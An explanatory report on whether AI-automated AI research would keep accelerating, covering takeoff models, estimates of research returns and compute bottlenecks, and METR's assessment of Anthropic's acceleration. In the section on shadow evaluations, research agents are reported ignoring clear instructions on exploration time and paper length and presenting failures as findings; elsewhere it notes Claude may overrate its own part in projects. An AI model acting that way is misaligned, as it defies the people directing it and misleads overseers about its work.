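Automated AI research would keep accelerating if AI's ability to do research grew faster than the remaining problems got harder. Forecasters on both sides have tried to estimate whether it would, and most of their disagreement is about two or three quantities that nobody has measured well.

### How AI 2027 gets from research to a calendar

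Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario, start from a superhuman coder. This is an AI system that does the coding in AI research as well as a company's best coder, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. They assume that it arrives in March 2027 and that the company adds no training compute afterwards. Three further milestones lie ahead of it:

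- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, including the choice of experiments, with the same advantage in speed and numbers.
- A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the company's median researcher.
- Artificial superintelligence extends that kind of lead to every cognitive task.

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would take to cross it without AI help and how much AI speeds up research at its start and end.

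| Milestone | Research speed-up | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The 4 years leave out a 15% chance that the superhuman coder turns out to be a superhuman researcher already.

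Dividing 4 years by 5 would overstate the wait, because the speed-up rises as the work proceeds. If people alone would need *H* years, and the speed-up grows steadily from *m*₁ to *m*₂ over the course of the work, the gap takes

(*H*/*m*₁) × (1 − *m*₁/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁) years.

This gives just under five months for the first gap, three and a half for the next and two for the last, or about ten months in all. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which draws *H* from very wide ranges, has a median of a little over a year.

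The forecast of a one-year takeoff depends on AI's speed-up of research growing more than the difficulty does. Each gap would be much harder than the one before for people working without AI, but AI would cross the last gap fastest. The forecast's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence is very wide, running from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

Small changes to the inputs change the result a great deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that automating a median researcher takes ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and that reaching a superhuman researcher takes five more. This increases the total by half, to 15 years. They define the next gap as twice as wide, so the total must grow by half two more times, to almost 34 years, which gives the 19 years. If the superhuman researcher took ten extra years instead of five, the same reasoning would give 60 years instead of 19, and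 the three and a half months would become eleven months.

### Where the speed-ups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to try next.

They estimate that a superhuman researcher would make progress 25 times as fast. If everyone at the company worked 30 times faster on the same chips, they estimate that progress would be 7 times as fast, based on informal polls of Twitter users and of six safety researchers about how much people's work depends on computing power. Having 30 times as many workers would triple the sevenfold speedup, and making everyone as good as the best would multiply it by a further 2.5. They then cut the result to 26 because copies of one model may share its blind spots. They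 get 24 from a different survey, of five people who had worked at leading AI companies.

The agreement between 26 and 24 is less impressive than it looks because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, which Kokotajlo and Lifland derived from the answers of eight friends. They also tried multiplying the gains from each way such researchers could help, but rejected the result, 417, because it felt too high.

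Kokotajlo and Lifland have to extrapolate beyond the best human researcher, since there is nobody to survey there. The eight friends thought a company full of the best researchers would progress about three times as fast as one full of median researchers, just from choosing better experiments. Two more steps of that size multiply to roughly 10, which raises the estimated speedup from 25 times to 250. This assumes that extra skill speeds up research as much above the human range as within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this by arguing that the gains from skill show no sign of shrinking among the best people, so it would be a coincidence if they stopped exactly there. That is a reasonable argument against a ceiling at the human level, but it gives little idea of where the ceiling is.

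In December 2025, AI Futures Project added a disclaimer that its forecast depends substantially on intuitive judgment. It also replaced the forecast with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did, in significant part because it assumes smaller speed-ups before that point.

### One number instead of four milestones

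In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a simpler model that makes the condition for acceleration easier to see. They ask how research affects software efficiency, which is the AI capability a company gets from given hardware. Their key quantity, *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose a company's hardware is fixed and AI does all its research. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research in a month. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). So each doubling takes

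2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the later ones go as follows:

| *r* | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12, 7.1, 4.2 | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years |

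Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and gradually slows when it is below 1. But with *r* at 1.2, the first few doublings are hardly faster than they would be at exactly 1. The length of the first doubling can matter more than whether *r* is above 1. If it took one month instead of 12, a company with *r* at 1 would get its thousandfold gain in ten months without any acceleration. This is why Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also model how much progress speeds up when automation arrives and how far software is from its limits.

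Taken literally, the simple formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time for any *r* above 1. At *r* = 2, they would all happen within 41 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this can't happen unless the time needed to complete one cycle of the loop rapidly approaches zero. The formula doesn't include the time a company needs to train each new model and put it to work before that model can contribute.

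### Estimates of r

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2, which he later lowered to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland work backwards from their own forecast and get about 4. They report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who have written on the question for the research group Epoch AI, think *r* is probably near or below 1 when they account for the computing power and data that research uses. Erdil and Barnett add that if *r* did start above 1, it would soon fall below 1, and software would end up less than ten times as efficient.

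*r* must fall eventually as software approaches its limits, but opinions about those limits differ widely. Epoch's GATE model caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its present level, about 13 doublings away. Davidson's 2023 model has a default limit of a trillion times, or about 40 doublings.

The estimates are uncertain partly because companies don't publish how much research they do or what it achieves, so outsiders have to infer both. Estimates of how fast AI algorithms become more efficient range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for everything that goes into a large one. There are also fewer independent estimates than papers, since Davidson and Houlden say their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same earlier work.

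Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Economists usually measure how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old result. This misses results that a new method may reach but the old one couldn't with any amount of computing power. Davidson doubles his estimate of *r* to allow for this. Kokotajlo and Lifland think he should go further, which is their main reason for a higher figure. They are right that progress includes more than savings, but they have no way to measure the rest, so the gap between 1.2 and 4 is largely a difference of intuition.

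### When experiments need hardware

AI research requires experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips. The simple model includes only the thought. If a company gained a million brilliant AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe this situation with a constant-elasticity production function. Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *K* the hardware for experiments, both starting at 1 and equally important. Research output is then

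(½*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + ½*K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)),

where *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. If *K* stays at 1 and *σ* is below 1, even unlimited labour can't raise output above

2^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)).

At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 2 times the starting rate. At about 0.83 it is 32 times, and at 1 or above there is no ceiling. Demirer and colleagues' model of software development has a similar ceiling, but the limiting input is human work on later stages instead of chips.

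Any ceiling on research speed eventually ends the acceleration. Once research is nearly as fast as the hardware allows, doubling software efficiency again barely speeds it up, and the doublings start to take longer again. Even so, a company that reached a 32-fold speed-up could do ten years of research in under four months, while a company with a ceiling of 2 would need five years. That difference would matter much more to a government trying to keep up than whether research was still accelerating.

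The takeoff forecast gives a fairly high speed-up of 7 for people working 30 times faster on the same hardware. The equation above gives about 4 with an elasticity of 0.83 and just under 2 with an elasticity of 0.5.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate the elasticity from ten years of data on four AI companies. When they treated all experiments alike, they got about 2.6, which would mean labour easily replaces hardware. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they got about zero, which would mean labour can't replace hardware at all. The assumption matters because a company with ten times the chips can't run more experiments if each one needs ten times as many. The sample of four companies is also very small, and none of them has ever had a nearly unlimited supply of researchers. Davidson has argued for a value between about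 0.83 and 1, but he again relies on intuition. He thinks a huge number of superhuman researchers would surely find ways to speed up progress more than a few times, which is plausible.

Kokotajlo and Lifland respond to the bottleneck argument by saying that better researchers choose better experiments. Suppose running experiments takes up half of a research team's time and AI can't make it any faster. Speeding up the rest of the work could at most double the team's progress, but if AI also chose experiments that taught the team five times as much, progress could be far more than twice as fast. In the equation, this amounts to increasing *K* without buying chips, so it raises the ceiling. The reply is sound, but the size of the gain depends on how much better than the best people AI can be at choosing experiments, and the main evidence on that is the survey of eight friends.

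Hardware could also limit progress at a later stage, when the company trains the improved model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic gains have been much larger for big models than for small ones. If better algorithms help only with more training compute, a company with fixed hardware could find many improvements that it can't use. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) discuss this possibility in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and offer a less pessimistic explanation of the finding. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large models because they knew that more chips were coming. AI researchers who expected no more chips might look for different algorithms.

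### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and his co-authors, nine economists and AI researchers, have made the most careful attempt to say whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. By this they mean that progress would go on speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and every other outside input stopped growing. In their model this requires

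return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1.

The return to research is essentially *r*, which is estimated by comparing how fast algorithms have become more efficient with how fast research inputs have grown. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is set to 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles just to keep the pace steady. Each 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which is about 15% more research per point.

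The estimate of how much each point has raised productivity starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, and it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between those two releases, Anthropic's staff reported that a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every eight points, or about 9% per point. The loop needs a doubling every 4.5 points, so its strength would be 4.5/8, or about 0.56.

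Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures, the same arithmetic gives a strength of 0.14 to 0.28.

Naam's estimate is close to the bottom of that range. He thinks the loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2 if 1 is the strength needed. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects it to do so autonomously at some point. But he divides self-improvement into five types, and only the last is runaway growth. The other four bring higher productivity or greater autonomy, but each further gain is harder to find. He doubts that AI will go beyond them without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also concludes that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities, since OpenAI's own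 models still need help with many research tasks that take a person only minutes. He says he could well be wrong, as many forecasters who underestimated AI have been.

These results are much less firm than they look, because the calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, based on a 2024 estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times a year, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% a point to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. An estimate of 1.5 times a year would raise the threshold above 40%.

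An average over 16 points is also a poor guide to the latest point. Suppose AI had made engineers only 1.5 times as productive after ten of those points and four times as productive after all 16 (the first figure is invented). Each of the last six points would then have raised productivity by over 15%, and the loop would have crossed the threshold even though the average didn't show it. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect has been growing. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

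The calculation also leaves out the revenue and investment that better AI brings in, which pay for the chips, data and staff used to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but not in their numerical estimates, partly because it works more slowly. The loop matters a good deal to how fast the industry moves in practice, though it makes little difference to whether a company could improve its AI in secret on fixed hardware.

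In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but find none of the evidence overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, so their note is not proof that no intelligence explosion is coming.

A weak loop today doesn't refute the fast-takeoff view, because the calculations describe different stages of automation. Eth and Davidson's model describes a company in which AI already does all the research, so doubling efficiency doubles research effort by assumption. The other calculations describe companies where people still do much of the work and slow down the rest. Both could be right, since the loop could stay well below full strength while AI is an assistant and pass the threshold for acceleration when the last human bottleneck disappears. That would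 require *r* to be high enough and experiments not to become the new bottleneck. If experiments accounted for half of research and the elasticity were exactly 1, *r* would have to be above 2, and Davidson's later estimate of 1.2 would fall well short.

### Accelerations that fade

Progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues consider such growth spurts likely because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training involves two computations that cost the same, and AI makes one a thousand times cheaper but can't improve the other. Efficiency rises quickly at first, but the total cost never falls by more than half. Some improvements also have a limit. If a piece of code uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

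Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several well-known researchers have remarked that AI can now contribute to frontier research on its own, but that it takes only the low-hanging fruit. A company that gets such a robot will have a very good first month, but it shouldn't expect the same pace all year, because the low-hanging fruit will run out.

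The acceleration might also stay narrow, because AI needs only the abilities that help with AI research to keep the loop going. It could improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, writing software and proving theorems while barely getting better at running a business. In that case, the AI companies could be right about their research and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

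They also describe how it could become broad. An AI system trying to score better on benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow learning from practice.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines far surpass people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he thinks its defenders have offered very little. He also gives several reasons to expect that growth won't keep accelerating: good ideas become harder to find, progress is limited by whichever part of the process is slowest to improve, computer hardware faces physical limits, and large increases in computing power tend to bring only modest increases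 in intelligence. Thorstad is responding mainly to Good, Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers, but his objections also apply to the forecasters of 2025.

Thorstad is right that the burden of proof falls on those who predict an intelligence explosion. Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines, but the mathematics doesn't support that certainty. The estimates of *r* address the kind of challenge Thorstad makes, but they are too uncertain to meet it.

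The objection that ideas get harder to find is weaker than it appears, because *r* already accounts for diminishing returns. Thorstad cites Bloom's finding that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 21 times over that period while research effort doubled only about four times, which corresponds to an *r* of roughly 5. With those returns, a loop in which better chips did the research could still have accelerated, even though ideas were becoming much harder to find. Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find in AI software, which nobody knows.

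To support the claim about modest gains, Thorstad cites work showing that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear improvement in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. An older post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, makes a similar point about chess. According to the post, if the speed at which a machine can improve itself depends only on the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence would grow barely faster than in a straight line, with no explosion. The post describes it as very plausible, but not certain, that designing machines is like this.

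Linear progress on a test doesn't rule out an explosion, because the same progress can be exponential on another scale. In chess, each extra hundred Elo points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by the same amount, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in odds. The Epoch index is similar, rising by a fixed number of points each time computing power doubles. Cunningham and colleagues still find that a loop could sustain itself if each point added enough to research. The useful question is therefore how much more research a company gets done for each extra point.

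Thorstad's point about physical limits is a better reason to doubt that growth will continue for very long than to expect it to stop soon, particularly since much of the forecast progress comes from software.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that even if better software can't sustain the loop, AI could improve chip technology and then help produce more chips. It considers an explosion that draws on software, chip technology and chip production "very likely" to accelerate eventually. The historical returns to chip research make this believable. But new chips often need a new factory, so this loop would face the kind of delays that Narayanan and Kapoor expect everywhere else.

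## What do measurements of automated AI research show?

AI does a large share of the everyday work at the companies that build it, and it has probably helped one of them, Anthropic, develop better models sooner. The size of that speedup is far less certain. Most published figures measure how much work AI does, which is fairly easy to count, and only a few estimate its effect on AI progress.

### How much of the work does AI do?

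Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to its post *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic calculated these figures itself, and they weight every line of code equally, whether it belongs to a chart-drawing script or changes how the company trains its models.

A September 2026 chart in Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development uses an index of how far AI has automated the company's research. At the fourth level of the index, Claude "leads" the work and people still supervise it. The share of research that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models did the rating, so the index would be too high if Claude tends to overrate its own part in a project.

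Neither share measures how fast research progresses. Suppose a team finishes 100 tasks a month and AI starts leading 26 of them. If the people freed from those tasks finish 26 others, the team gets 26% more done. If everyone was already waiting for chips to run experiments, the team gets nothing more done. And if the team took on those 26 tasks only because AI made them easy, the share rises without freeing anyone's time.

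People still extrapolate the index. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. But six months of rapid growth from almost nothing is a poor guide to how fast AI will automate the last tasks. Companies usually start by giving AI the tasks it does best, so the remaining tasks are likely to be harder for it.

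### How much faster do researchers think they are?

In an informal Slack poll in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

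These votes deserve little weight. Staff cast them with emoji, and METR, which reviewed them, considered them very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and for the wording and coarseness of its questions. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

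Even accurate answers would measure individual researchers' output rather than the company's progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in the time one used to take is ten times as productive by one count. But the extra nine are ones that didn't seem worth a day's work before, and all ten still need chips to run. Individual researchers could easily become twelve times as productive by this count while the company progresses only twice as fast, or less.

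### Can agents answer a research question by themselves?

Most tests of AI's research ability give an agent a fixed metric to improve, such as how fast a small model trains. Agents have beaten human experts at several such tasks. Other projects have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, and one got a paper into the main proceedings of a leading language-research conference. But conference review is very inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones.

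Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a different method, called a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer because it wasn't on the web. The graders had spent months on the same question, so they could tell whether the agent had made any progress.

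They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for experiments, its own computer and web access. The original authors rejected both results.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
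| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions close to those the human authors had taken. They then tested those ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, found nothing, and presented the failure as a finding. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Both finished with hours remaining and more than half of the model credit unspent.

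The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also ignored clear instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, so neither paper met the conference's formal requirements.

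Kirgis and colleagues tested whether the software connecting the model to its tools had caused the failures. They repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, the company's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan are on the study's core team, and the result suits their view, although their many co-authors include staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper describes its evidence as early. Two cases are not enough to support the title that Narayanan and Kapoor gave the paper in their list of essays, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

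Still, the overall scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, and only a very biased grader would give a good paper either score. The study is decent evidence that in mid-2026 a researcher could not hand a whole project to an agent and get useful science back. It doesn't test what happens when a person checks the work after ten hours and tells the agent to drop a bad idea, which is much closer to how AI companies use their models.

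### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the effect on progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, but Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

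From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The reviewers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. Anthropic declined a few requests that it considered too sensitive. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

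METR compared the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the staff on the project concluded that the company was now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimates of the change in its growth rate vary a good deal:

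| What METR or Anthropic did | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure in its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Three of these, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. People outside the company had only the released models to judge from, so they couldn't have seen as much of the acceleration.

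The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the main estimate because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and changing that assumption gives results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

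Another problem is that the figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggested that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later growth look too fast, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, METR's main figure is too high.

METR did have evidence beyond the index, including some it couldn't publish. Its staff also don't seem to have set out to find this result. Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

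### Was AI the cause?

METR's tentative guess is that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI. That allows a rough estimate of research uplift, which compares a laboratory with the same laboratory working without AI. If progress is *A* times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share *s* of the increase, the uplift is

*A* / (1 + (1 − *s*)(*A* − 1)).

With *A* at 2 and *s* at 0.8, the uplift is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes the same figure from METR's report. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for *A* gives an uplift of 1.2 to 2.1 if the 80% is right. The true figure could be slightly higher, because some of Anthropic's staff were already using AI during the earlier period.

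The 80% figure is a shaky judgment. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Computing power is the obvious rival explanation, since better models have always come partly from bigger training runs. METR says it is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. Steady growth would have kept Anthropic's progress at its old pace, so it can't by itself explain a doubling. But even when a company's compute grows steadily over the years, the size of its models can rise in occasional large jumps. Claude Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Claude Opus, Anthropic's previous flagship, so part of the faster progress may come from a single jump in size that won't happen again every year.

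dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph to test this. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the points quite well. A jump with no lasting change in the rate fits badly, and METR had already argued against it. So model size may explain some of the increase without explaining it away.

In a LessWrong comment posted after METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist raised a harder objection (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024). OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced its "thinking" models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed a similar one in late 2025, with steady growth before and after it. Anthropic may simply have benefited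 from the same training method a year later than OpenAI.

METR agrees that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and it lists an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic as one reason it may have overstated the acceleration. But it also thinks AI's contribution grew over the following year until it accounted for most of the acceleration. If the pace doubled in late 2025 and has stayed level since, as nostalgebraist reads the data, then the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's help increased. That is possible, since the gains from a new training method do run out, but it would be quite a coincidence. The pace may instead have kept rising, and METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently gone up again.

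Further releases could help decide between these explanations. If Anthropic was only catching up, its progress should stay on the new line or slow down. If AI is responsible, progress should speed up further as the models get better at research, unless something else holds it back.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could keep its conclusions, state that Anthropic had removed material, and describe in general terms which findings depended on that material. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

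Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

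His reason is a fair one for hiding methods but a weaker one for hiding results, since rivals would learn much less from a graph of how quickly some internal quantity has grown than from a description of how the company achieved that growth. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was methods and how much was results. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks to progress, which matter a lot for planning. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

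Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out, and a company in that position might want investors to hear that it is speeding up. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow down, and the report supported that argument too. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, so neither motive is a good reason to reject the estimate, though both are reasons to want someone else to see the evidence.

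### What Anthropic had told the public before

In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version that was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

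The September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Then, in the week that METR published, Anthropic said in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) is the source for this quotation. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic project or see the unredacted report.

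Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for that threshold. The company must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from other inputs. Cotra thinks the company has already met both. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it plausible that the company's models as of mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold. It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

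Cotra may be right, but METR's figures aren't enough to establish it. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, and METR thinks Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace from those years without doubling its fastest earlier pace. Its successive statements differ mostly over whether the speedup is above or below a factor of 2, and the measurements are much too rough to tell.

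### From a faster pace to a compounding one

An uplift of 1.7 is far more than most forecasters expected by late 2026, and it alarmed those who expect a fast takeoff. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of his group, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They estimate that AI progress is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

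The comparison favours sceptics less than it first appears, because the multiplier in *AI 2027* excludes the half of progress that comes from computing power. If AI leaves that half unchanged, algorithms have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to make total progress 1.7 times as fast. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI must speed up the research work itself by even more than that, because of diminishing returns and the limited supply of chips for experiments.

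The same obstacles could also slow the next doubling, and METR's report doesn't show whether better models would overcome them.

A doubled pace is also different from a compounding one. On dprkay's version of METR's graph, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year. If that rate holds, every further 29 points will take 12 months. If each 29-point gain instead doubled the pace, the next 29 points would take about nine months, the following 29 just over four, and the 29 after that about two. Cotra warns in a subtitle that the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, a conclusion that depends heavily on that condition.

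With only one year of data, it is hard to distinguish a steeper straight line from the beginning of such a curve. The graph includes only a handful of models, and two of them seem to be earlier or later versions of others on it, with scores 1.6 or 1.7 points apart, which is about three weeks of progress at the current rate. Lifland and colleagues have moved their forecast by more than a year based on an estimate, though METR itself would not be surprised if the true value were anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Lifland and colleagues also say their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would undermine the main conclusion.

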